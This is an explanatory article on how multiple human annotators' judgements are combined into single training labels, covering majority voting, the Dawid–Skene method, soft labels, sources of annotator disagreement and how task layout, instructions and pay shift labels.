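# How combining human labels into one affects uncertainty and provenance in AI training data

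## How several judgements become one label

Data annotation means attaching judgements to raw material, such as photographs, comments, medical scans or a chatbot's answers, so that a computer program can learn from them. The people who make these judgements are called annotators. Some are specialists, and many are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through a website. The program that learns is called a model. The judged items it learns from are its training data, and a separate set, the test data, is used to check it afterwards. Projects often give the same item to several annotators, because people make mistakes and see things differently. But the software for training and testing models is usually designed for one answer per item, so somebody has to turn the several judgements into a single recorded value, a step called aggregation.

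*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes three forms of judgement: labelling (naming the species of a plant), evaluation (scoring an essay, or picking the better of two AI answers) and production (writing a caption for a video). Aggregation mostly concerns labelling and evaluation, because free text is usually hard to merge.

### From instructions to a published file

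In *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon describe a project to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on English Wikipedia's discussion pages. That was far too many for people to read, so the researchers set out to train a model on a small part of them. They tested several wordings of a question for annotators on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. It asked whether the comment contained a personal attack or harassment, with boxes to tick for the kind: aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, quoted from someone else, or other.

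Attacks made up only about 1% of a random sample of comments, so the researchers added some 78,000 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. Crowdworkers first had to answer ten test questions, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than 70% right, which removed roughly the worst 2%. The remaining workers were given more test questions during the work. At least ten people judged each comment. Before combining the judgements, the researchers removed contradictory answers and comments that most workers had flagged as not English.

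Each of those steps involved a choice. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience, and they found many such choices missing from published accounts. One interviewee had marked gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team switched from judging single sentences to judging longer exchanges because agreement went up, but this meant that a remark a lawyer made three times was counted once.

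Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend annotating in rounds, checking each batch, fixing the instructions or retraining annotators, and aggregating the labels only once their quality is good enough. Of the 298 publications they examined in which people had annotated or written the data, 68 reported such a process.

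A published dataset can retain very little about the judgements behind its labels. TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, distributes a related set of about 224,000 Wikipedia comments. Each row has an identifier, the text, its language, and a 0 or 1 for toxicity and for each of five subtypes, such as threats and insults. A 1 means that the majority of annotators chose that attribute. No column records the individual votes or who cast them. The dataset's page refers readers to *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a release of toxicity judgements that includes some demographic data on each worker, but the TensorFlow version contains none of that data.

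### Three rules for combining answers

Majority voting keeps the label that most annotators chose, called the voted label. Ties need a separate rule. Some projects discard the item, and others ask one more annotator. A few projects require all annotators, or all but one, to agree.

Averaging suits scores, but a mean can badly misrepresent a divided group. *WAC* (2020), a corpus of Wikipedia conversations for detecting abuse, has ten judgements per comment. It combines yes/no answers by majority vote and averages scores from −2 (very abusive) to 2 (very healthy). If five people give a comment −2 and five give it 2, the mean is 0, or neutral, an opinion none of the ten held. The mean of yes/no answers is more informative because it equals the share of people who said yes. For Wikipedia comments, *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) uses the majority's answer as one possible target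 for the model and the percentage who said yes as another.

Adjudication, in the narrow sense, means that an expert examines the item and decides its label. It is slow and expensive, but it can catch errors that a majority vote would miss. As Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) point out in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, the expert is often one of the researchers running the study. The choice between a vote and an expert matters more when the question is more detailed. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) compared the two methods on social media posts that three annotators each had judged for sexism. The methods agreed 97% of the time on whether a post was sexist, and 84% of the time on which of eleven kinds of sexism it showed. Pandya and colleagues add that the expert's label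 carries the expert's own biases.

Voting is the most common of the three methods. Of the datasets in which Klie and colleagues expected aggregation, 34% used a majority vote and 14% used manual curation. For another 46%, the method was unclear or unreported. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 346 papers, still describes majority voting as standard practice.

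Voting is a reasonable way to combine labels because it requires no more labelling once the answers are in, and three or five people per item are often enough to produce a winner. It also suits the usual way of training a classifier, which compares the classifier's output with one correct category. Three of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but that they still needed a single label for the next step.

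Combining labels also protects against careless work. Suppose every comment has a right answer and each annotator finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. One annotator is wrong on 20% of comments, the majority vote of three annotators on about 10%, and the majority vote of five on about 6%. Wulczyn and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. They used small groups of annotators to predict the majority verdict of ten other people, and scored the predictions by how often a comment the ten had called an attack ranked above one they had not (100 is perfect, 50 is guessing). A single annotator scored 88.5, three together 95.5, and ten together 98.5.

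The arithmetic rests on the assumptions that annotators err independently and that there is one right answer. Statistical methods that estimate each annotator's reliability can relax the further assumption that all annotators are equally good, but they usually still produce a single label. Prabhakaran and colleagues object to the idea of one right answer for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. If an annotator understands a comment but judges it differently from the majority, outvoting that person doesn't remove an error.

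### Seven against three

Take a comment that ten annotators read. Seven say that it is abusive, three say that it is not, and the file records "abusive". That word is compatible with five different votes:

| Vote (abusive : not abusive) | Recorded label | Share saying "abusive" | Entropy of the vote, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | abusive | 100% | 0 |
| 9 : 1 | abusive | 90% | 0.47 |
| 8 : 2 | abusive | 80% | 0.72 |
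| 7 : 3 | abusive | 70% | 0.88 |
| 6 : 4 | abusive | 60% | 0.97 |

Entropy measures how spread out a set of answers is. With p standing for the share of annotators who chose each label, the formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p. For the seven-to-three vote that gives −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3), or about 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits. Unanimity gives 0, and an even split between two labels gives 1, the maximum for a yes/no question. The recorded label puts everything on one answer, so its entropy is 0 whatever the vote was. (With natural logarithms the same vote comes to 0.61, so it is worth checking the units before comparing papers.)

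Besides the vote count, the file omits who the three dissenters were and why they disagreed. One may have taken the insult for a quotation, another may know the phrase as banter between friends, and the third may have clicked without reading. Even projects that collect some of this information may not use it. The Wikipedia workers ticked boxes for the kind of attack, but Wulczyn and colleagues did not use these extra answers in their study. The file also doesn't record whether the ten workers had two minutes or ten seconds for each comment, or how much they were paid.

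A few terms describe what a project could keep instead, and what a model does with it.

The comment's label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each label, here 70% "abusive" and 30% "not abusive". The term can also mean the shares we would find if we asked a great many people, which ten answers can only estimate.

A soft label is a training target that gives each possible label a probability. For a comment that annotators split seven to three, Wulczyn and colleagues write the soft label as [0.3, 0.7] and the voted label as [0, 1]. Soft labels don't have to come from people's answers. A common technique called label smoothing lowers the probability of every voted label, so that the winning label might get 0.9 for both a unanimous comment and a six-to-four one. The resulting soft labels contain no information about disagreement.

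Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its own preferred answer, say 0.9 for "abusive". Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. A calibrated model should be right on about 90 of 100 comments for which its confidence is 0.9. Calibration applies only to sets of predictions, and it depends on what counts as right. Kohli (2026) notes in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that the standard measure counts agreement with the voted label. If annotators split 62%, 25% and 13% over three labels and a model reports 62% for the first, the model counts as underconfident by that measure.

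A score of 0.7 from a model trained on soft labels is therefore a prediction that 70% of annotators would call the comment an attack, as Wulczyn and colleagues explain. If the model was trained on voted labels, the same score is the probability that most annotators would. The two scores can differ widely, because when 70% of people would call a comment an attack, a large panel is almost certain to vote that way.

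### A divided public or a small panel

A seven-to-three vote might reflect a comment that divides people, or it might be an accident of which ten people answered. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, ran an experiment that distinguishes these two explanations. The task was to read a sentence and decide whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They took items on which five earlier annotators had split three to two and collected 100 new judgements for each.

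In one item, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Three of the first five called this "correct" and two called it "neither". The hundred split 50 to 50. In another item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The first five again split three to two for "correct", but 93 of the hundred answered "neither". The first five votes were the same for both items, even though people are evenly divided on the first and nearly all disagree with the recorded label on the second.

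When a hundred people labelled each item, the majority label changed for 25% of the items from one collection and 32% from another. The researchers had deliberately chosen items with the closest votes, and the changes they found amount to about 4% and 5% of the full collections. The hundred people had also passed a screening test that about 40% of applicants failed, so the larger number of people may not explain every change.

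If the ten annotators are a random sample of the public, their seven yes answers are compatible with a true share of yes answers from about 40% to 89% (a 95% interval). Seventy out of a hundred would narrow that to between 60% and 78%. Even if the public were split in half, about a third of ten-person panels would split at least seven to three, in one direction or the other. If the true share is 70%, the majority of a three-person panel would still vote "not abusive" 22% of the time.

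Most benchmarks also collect three to five judgements per item, according to Kohli, who trained models on random subsets of the hundred judgements to see when extra annotators stop helping. About ten per item were enough to bring a model's probabilities close to the share of people who chose each label, but models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people more than others. Kohli expects the pattern to carry over to other tasks, though not the exact numbers. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports little gain beyond 20 annotators for estimating how polarised opinions are. Datasets with that many annotators are scarce, partly because they are expensive. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found few public datasets that have both many items and the individual responses.

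Asking more people reduces only the uncertainty that comes from having a small panel. The parachute item was still evenly split after a hundred answers, and there is no reason to think a thousand would resolve the disagreement.

### The spread of judgements and the record of their origin

Prabhakaran and colleagues sort published datasets into four levels. The first, and most common, gives one aggregated label per item. The second gives the label distribution. The third gives each person's answers under an anonymous identifier, so users can see whether the same annotator keeps dissenting. The fourth adds information about the annotators, such as age, gender or the values they expressed in a survey. Prabhakaran and colleagues also ask dataset makers to document how they recruited annotators and assigned the work. This is part of what one might call label provenance, the record of who made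 a label, when, with what instructions, tools and pay, and how the project settled disputes.

The spread of judgements and the record of their origin can be lost independently, so the levels are not a strict ladder. One file might label the comment "70% abusive" and give nothing more, leaving readers unable to tell whether the three dissenters came from a community where the phrase is harmless. Another might label it "abusive" and include the exact question, the date, the pay, the pass mark on the test and a description of the ten workers, but not whether any of them disagreed. Wulczyn and colleagues kept the shares for their Wikipedia comments and trained better models with them, yet they describe their 4,053 workers as people "whom we know little about" and warn that Wikipedia's own editors might draw the line at a personal attack somewhere else. Collecting another ten votes on each comment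 would make the percentages more precise without adding any information about the first ten voters.

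## Error, ambiguity and difference of opinion

When three annotators out of ten call a comment "not abusive", each may have done so for a different reason. An annotator's label can differ from other people's for at least three reasons.

The annotator may have made a mistake. People click the wrong button, misread the instructions or, as *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes, get tired and briefly stop paying attention. If they looked again, they would change their answer.

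The item may have more than one reasonable reading. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, give an example from a conversation about railway freight. One speaker asks the other to hook an engine to a boxcar and "send it to Corning". "It" could be the engine or the boxcar, and since the two travel together, it may not matter which. An annotator asked what "it" refers to could reasonably pick either.

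Annotators may also disagree because they apply different standards. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) imagine two people judging the sentence "You're being ridiculous". One finds it offensive every time and the other never does. Both understand the sentence, but they have different thresholds for what counts as offensive.

Error, ambiguity and difference of opinion are not always easy to tell apart. Chew and colleagues also describe an annotator who thinks sarcasm is offensive but keeps failing to notice it. Missing it is a mistake by the annotator's own standard, but it looks like leniency to anyone who sees only the labels.

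No general rule seems to hold for how much disagreement comes from error, ambiguity or difference of opinion. Uma and colleagues report that in Phrase Detectives, a collection in which people decide what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, 64% of items have some disagreement, and ambiguity explains about 13% of those cases. In OntoNotes, a collection built for a similar task, ambiguity explains 31% of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that pure error accounts for fewer than 25% of disagreements in two datasets of people's preferences between AI answers. These studies count different things, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

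### The argument for one true label

The case for combining judgements into one label can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every item has a true label.
2. Annotators make their errors independently of one another.
3. Each annotator is right more often than chance.
4. So the more annotators vote, the more likely the winning label is to be the true one.

The premises are open to doubt, but for yes/no questions the conclusion follows from them. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a version of this result in 1785, with juries in mind.

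The third premise usually holds on average, but the argument needs it to hold for each item. If annotators are right only 40% of the time on some kind of comment, a majority vote of three will be right 35% of the time and a majority vote of eleven only 25%, so adding annotators makes the result worse. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, point out that some cases are so complex that most raters get them wrong and the real experts are a minority.

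Differences in difficulty also undermine the second premise. Suppose that annotators judge easy comments correctly 90% of the time and sarcastic ones 40% of the time, and that four comments in five are easy and the rest are sarcastic. Each annotator is then right on 80% of comments. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three annotators would be right on 90% of comments, as before, and a majority vote of eleven on 99%. But many annotators misjudge the same sarcastic comments, so the actual figure is about 85% for both panels. It falls towards 80% with still larger panels, because the majority gets nearly every easy comment right and nearly every sarcastic one wrong. Shared instructions and pressure to agree can also lead annotators to make the same errors.

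The first premise is the hardest to test. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that it makes sense for questions such as what the capital of Italy is or whether an image contains a bird. It makes less sense for whether a comment is toxic. Annotators also disagree about grammar. Uma and colleagues describe a project in which annotators labelling parts of speech split over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective. Experts and non-experts disagreed about the same kinds of words, and more detailed guidelines did not settle the hard cases.

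A guideline can define "stone" as a noun, which makes that the true label by rule and leaves annotators only to follow it. This may be acceptable for grammar. For abuse, writing such a rule means choosing whose standard counts, and somebody has to defend that choice. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because a large panel will still produce a winning label when there is no true one, and the winning label doesn't show that a true one was missing.

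### Estimating who is right without an answer key

Majority voting gives every annotator the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered an alternative. They were working on patient records, which contain errors of measurement, and they wanted to know how often each observer was wrong even though nobody had the true answers. Their model makes three assumptions:

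- Each item has a hidden true label, and each label has some overall frequency. Perhaps 30% of comments are truly abusive.
- Each annotator has an error table (usually called a confusion matrix), which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. One annotator might say "abusive" for 85% of truly abusive comments and for 5% of harmless ones.
- Once the true label is fixed, annotators answer independently, and their tables stay the same throughout the work.

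If we knew the error tables, we could work out the probable true labels. If we knew the true labels, we could fill in the error tables by counting. We know neither, so the method alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the share of votes for each.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and count how often each annotator gave each answer. This yields the error tables and the overall frequency of each label.
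3. Use those tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure is an example of expectation–maximisation, or EM. The third step uses Bayes' rule:

P(true label is k | votes) ∝ π(k) × Πₐ θₐ(k, vₐ)

Here π(k) is the overall frequency of label k, vₐ is the answer that annotator a gave, and θₐ(k, vₐ) is the probability, from that annotator's table, of giving this answer when the true label is k. Πₐ means we multiply over all annotators, and ∝ means we then rescale the results to add up to 1.

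Suppose three annotators answer a yes/no question, and both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. Anna, who is right 90% of the time whichever answer is true, says yes. Ben and Carla, who are each right 60% of the time, say no.

- If the truth is yes, Anna is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If the truth is no, Anna is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

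The probability of yes is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. The majority said no, but the method records yes.

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that this calculation is a weighted vote. In the yes/no case, an annotator with accuracy q adds ln(q / (1 − q)) to the side they chose. Anna's vote adds about 2.2 and each of the others adds about 0.4, so it would take six people like Ben to outvote her. The starting odds matter too. If only 1% of items were truly "yes", as with personal attacks on Wikipedia, the same three votes would give a 4% probability of "yes".

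### What the 0.8 means

The 0.8 is the probability that the item's true label is yes, assuming that it has a true label and that the error tables are right. It doesn't mean that 80% of people would say yes, and only one of the three labelers did.

The difference is obvious with a larger panel. Suppose ten people as accurate as Anna say yes and twenty as accurate as Ben say no. The odds in favour of yes are now 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. Almost no doubt remains, but the panel still disagrees, with two thirds saying no.

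The method also cannot distinguish an annotator who consistently sees things differently from one who makes random mistakes. Suppose ten annotators label 100 comments, and nine of them agree that 20 are abusive and the rest harmless. The tenth, Dana, marks those 20 as abusive and also 20 mocking comments that the others consider harmless. The method will settle on the majority's labels, so Dana's error table will show that she calls 25% of harmless comments abusive. Her table would look the same if she had clicked "abusive" on a random quarter of the harmless comments. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the model assumes that an item affects an annotator's answer only through its true label. It therefore cannot represent the fact that all of Dana's "errors" are mocking comments.

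A method that estimates annotators' accuracy can count a frequent dissenter's answers as evidence for the opposite label. If it estimates that an annotator is right only 10% of the time on a yes/no question, that person's "no" becomes strong evidence for "yes". This is useful against saboteurs, but it would also reverse the answers of a sincere minority who usually disagreed with everyone else.

Researchers have since addressed several weaknesses of the original model. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill and colleagues, 2009) introduced a method that estimates the difficulty of each image as well as the skill of each annotator. The method outperformed majority voting on both simulated and real data, and it at least partly solves the problem of the sarcastic comments. The original model also has to estimate many quantities. On a five-point scale, each annotator's error table has 20 free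 entries, which is a lot to estimate for someone who has judged only 30 items. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) found that the original model fits such data too closely, and proposed versions in which annotators share all or part of a table. There was also no early proof that the method would find the right tables. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) reviews later work that established when the votes are enough to determine the tables.

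The method is still in use, and the annotators can now be language models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied it to labels from two models that had sorted programmers' comments about their use of AI. The researchers used 400 human-labelled examples to set the initial error tables. They also had to assume that the two models err independently, which is questionable if the models were trained on similar text.

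All of these versions retain the first premise. They improve the estimate of the true label for an item that has one.

### The case against a single truth

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) call the notion of a single correct answer an "antiquated ideal". They list seven myths about annotation that mostly derive from it, including the belief that disagreement is bad. They propose "crowd truth" instead, in which many people's answers to the same item together show the range of reasonable interpretations.

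Aroyo and Welty go further, arguing that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and closely tied to agreement. Taken literally, this makes it hard to say that doctors who all missed a tumour were wrong. The case against single labels requires much less, since one can believe there is a fact about the tumour and still doubt there is a fact about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive.

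Plank makes a more modest claim and supplied the term that many researchers now use, "human label variation". It means plausible variation in annotation that arises because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is uncertain, people really disagree, or several answers are correct. It excludes errors caused by slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that two views can't both hold. The term covers both ambiguous items and differing standards, so calling a difference human label variation rules out error but doesn't show which of the other two causes produced it.

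Perspectivism is the view that datasets should take account of these differences rather than only remove them. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version. Weak perspectivists collect many judgements of each item but may still combine them into one label at the end. Strong perspectivists keep all the judgements while training and testing the model. Both versions apply to more than matters of taste. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, repeats this point.

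In one medical study that Cabitza and colleagues use as evidence, 13 radiology experts diagnosed 427 images, and no expert agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. They conclude that the majority label represented the experts poorly. That may be so, but a diagnosis is meant to be correct, which is a different goal from representing the experts. Experts who sometimes made mistakes while looking for one true answer would also produce figures like these.

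### Does the disagreement go away?

The best evidence comes from textual inference, the kind of task that produced the parachute and headphones items. Researchers had long treated it as a task with right answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked whether disagreements about it were just noise. They had 50 people rate each of 500 pairs of statements, drawn from five datasets, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". They removed 14 people whose answers had little relation to anyone else's, and others who had given too few usable answers. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

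They reasoned that if disagreement is noise around a true answer, the ratings should form a single bell curve, wide for hard pairs and narrow for easy ones. If people interpret a pair in two different ways, the ratings should form two clusters. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings, fitted both models to the rest, and checked which better predicted those ten.

For 20% of the pairs, the ratings had a substantial second cluster. People were split, for instance, over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Where the two models differed, the one that allowed several clusters usually predicted the unseen ratings better. Most pairs had only one cluster, so the study supports the older view for most items in these datasets but contradicts it for a sizeable minority.

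Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because single sentences lack context and they fill in the missing details differently. They presented new material as single words, as sentences or with a full paragraph. Disagreement increased with context, with the variance of the ratings rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They acknowledge that fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of this increase. Their measure of separate clusters, which fatigue should affect less, rose between words and sentences but then stayed level. This suggests that the full paragraph didn't resolve existing differences of interpretation, though it didn't clearly create new ones.

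Nie and colleagues' dataset, ChaosNLI, is much larger, with 100 judgements for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds are closely split inference items such as the parachute one. The other 1,532 come from a task in which people read the beginning and end of a short story and choose the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between. Levels of agreement on the stories tended towards the extremes, with many items on which nearly everyone agreed and many on which people were heavily divided. The selection of close votes can't explain this result, because the researchers used a complete evaluation set for this task.

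A second group of 100 people also labelled 200 items from each of the dataset's three parts. On a scale where 0 means identical label distributions and 1 means completely different ones, the average distance between the two groups was between 0.04 and 0.07. A distribution that gave every label the same probability would have scored between 0.30 and 0.38.

This shows that the distributions are reproducible, but random error is reproducible too. If everyone had a 30% chance of clicking the wrong button, two groups of 100 would both split about 70 to 30. The quality checks are stronger evidence against carelessness. About one item in ten was a hidden test with a nearly unanimous answer, and the researchers blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. The remaining workers averaged about 92%. People who slip on 8% of easy items could slip more often on hard ones, but slips alone seem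 unlikely to produce an even split. The workers also knew that low accuracy could disqualify them, so any pressure they felt was to give the expected answer.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Even so, some disagreement is error, and a project that treats every dissenting vote as a valuable perspective will preserve misclicks. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to separate errors from valid disagreement. Four annotators, most of them students of computational linguistics, labelled 500 inference items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item several labels, but had to write a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they read all the reasons for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted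 their own reason for it.

In one item, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, then judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two answered that the text didn't give enough information to decide, since it mentions only how low the price might go. One said the statement was correct and one said it was incorrect, but both later rejected their own reasons. The apparent three-way difference of opinion was therefore two errors and one valid label.

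Of the 500 items, 188 had at least one such error. The annotators gave an average of 1.76 different labels per item, and 1.50 remained after they reviewed their own reasons, so removing the errors left much of the variation. The researchers expected these items to divide people, so these results don't apply to ordinary data.

The definition of error is also debatable. An annotator who rereads an answer next to three colleagues' reasons may notice a slip or may simply be persuaded, and both count as errors. If the other annotators decide instead, the number of valid labels falls to 1.28 per item, but this brings back a majority vote. The two tests can also conflict. Two of the other three annotators accepted the "incorrect" label for the $5 preprints, although the annotator who had given it did not.

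Weber-Genzel and colleagues also checked whether vote counts alone could reveal the errors. They ranked the labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen them. The 100 least-chosen labels included 35 errors, compared with about 15 for a random ranking. A rare answer is therefore somewhat more likely to be a mistake, but most of the rare answers were not mistakes. The top 100 included 47 errors when the ranking was based on the other annotators' opinions of the reasons, and 46 when GPT-4, then a leading language model, ranked the labels.

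Another approach is to compare each vote with the same annotator's other votes. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments that leave a premise unstated, with five judgements of each item. It treats a vote that is unusual for the annotator as a likely inconsistency, whereas a vote that fits the annotator's habits may reflect a real difference in interpretation. Dana always objects to mockery, so those objections would not be treated as likely inconsistencies. The approach requires a dataset that identifies who cast each vote, and it may misjudge people who respond thoughtfully to an unusual item.

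Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr data using two definitions of error. When error meant departing from the consensus, errors depended more on the item than on the annotator, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. When error meant an answer that the annotator later rejected, error rates varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. Ambiguous items had fewer errors under this definition, because annotators tended to stand by their answers where they disagreed with others. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is better described by individual truths than by a shared one.

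That conclusion may be too strong. There were only four annotators, and much of the difference between them could lie in how strictly they reviewed their answers. When a further analysis looked at who accepted whose reasons, differences between items were nearly as large as differences between the judges. Some pairs accepted each other's reasons more readily than others, but Chew and colleagues point out that such pairs might share a bad habit rather than a perspective. They say their method provides evidence towards human label variation but does not prove it.

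### Why a two-to-one vote cannot explain itself

Most datasets contain neither reasons nor second judgements. A typical item has three votes, perhaps two for "abusive" and one against. Consider three simplified explanations:

- **Mistakes.** The comment is abusive, and each annotator has a 20% chance of slipping.
- **Two readings.** Everyone can see both an abusive and a harmless reading, and has an 80% chance of choosing the abusive one.
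- **Different standards.** By the standards of 80% of people the comment is abusive, and by those of the other 20% it is not. Nobody ever slips.

| Explanation | Chance of a 2 : 1 vote for "abusive" | Chance that the dissenter gives the same answer again | When the dissenter reviews the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 38% | 20% | withdraws it |
| Two readings | 38% | 20% | accepts it, and the other answer too |
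| Different standards | 38% | 100% | defends it |

The chance of this vote is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38%, in all three cases, so the vote gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another. A hundred votes from a hundred different people wouldn't help either, because we'd expect a split of about 80 to 20 under all three. Asking the same people again can reveal different standards, but to tell a mistake from a second interpretation, we have to ask people for their reasons. Real items can combine all three causes, which makes them harder to tell apart.

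Statistical methods can estimate the share of error if they assume something about what error looks like, but with few votes the answer depends heavily on the method. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, used a collection of online comments, each labelled for emotion by about three people, to estimate how often even a perfect model would fail to match a randomly chosen annotator because people disagree. With seven broad emotion categories, the estimates ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the formula. Subtracting the estimated effect of carelessness lowered the 26% estimate to 20%.

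Collecting reasons takes each annotator longer, but it doesn't necessarily take more total time per item. The four VariErr annotators each spent about 26 hours on labels and reasons and another 15 on the review, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined. In the part of ChaosNLI those items came from, a worker typically took 13 seconds per judgement, so a hundred judgements took about 22 minutes. With a similar amount of annotators' time, a project can either measure quite precisely how many people disagree or learn something about why a few of them do.

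## How working conditions shape judgements

Error, ambiguity and difference of opinion concern the item and the people who judge it, but working conditions can also affect votes. A project that changed the question, the screen annotators see or the fee they are paid might get a different vote. Ten people split seven to three over the abusive comment, but under other conditions they could have split nine to one or six to four, even if the comment and their opinions of it were the same.

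### The same tweets on different screens

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a question can change the answers. For instance, people respond differently when asked whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should allow them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Annotation Sensitivity* and report an experiment on whether something similar happens with training data. They randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers in the United States to five layouts of the same task, which was to decide whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. In each layout, three people judged each of the 3,000 tweets.

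| Layout | Judged offensive | Judged hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

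The group that began by judging all its tweets for hate speech used that label 25% more often than the group that saw both questions on one screen. Even the small gap between 29.6% and 28.2% was statistically significant.

The single-screen layout takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use it. Survey respondents often settle for a good-enough answer, which may be why this layout produced the fewest labels of each kind. In the two layouts where annotators went through all their tweets twice, each label was more common in the group that started with it. One possible cause is tiredness in the second round.

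The voted labels also differed between layouts. For hate speech, agreement between the voted labels from any two layouts was between 0.48 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Layout does not explain all of this disagreement, because two panels of three people will often disagree even with identical screens. The experiment did not repeat a layout to measure how often. Kern and colleagues also trained models on each set of labels. Models trained on the one-screen labels were slightly less accurate at detecting offensive language, at 77% against 79% to 80% for the others (averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets). However, models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the other four, which is evidence against the idea that models learned a distinct notion of offensiveness from each layout.

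Working conditions also affect labels when language models replace human annotators. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports that the models' labels were reliable but sensitive to task design. Seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets three times under each of twelve defensible designs. The designs varied, for example, in whether a model answered both questions at once and whether it had to state its confidence.

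### Instructions, pay and time

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving too fast. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, applied this distinction to annotation. They asked 307 people to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. One group received only the standard that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help. A second group received rules that allowed no steps, permitted a doorstep of up to two centimetres and required a handrail on every ramp. A third group received incomplete rules that left out the two centimetres and the handrail.

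Annotators with the full rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with only the standard. The details missing from the incomplete rules seem to account for most of the improvement. But "right" meant agreeing with a researcher who had labelled the photographs using the full rules. An annotator given only the vague standard who accepted a ramp without a handrail was marked wrong, even if a wheelchair user could easily have managed it. The experiment therefore shows that people follow a rule better when they know it, which is a more limited result than an improvement in accuracy.

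Some annotators in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. The bonus raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, but the gain was statistically significant only among people with the full rules. This makes sense, because annotators who haven't been told about a handrail requirement can't apply it, however hard they try. Other evidence is mixed. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which performance pay made annotators more engaged and two in which it had no effect, and adds that higher flat fees don't consistently improve labels either.

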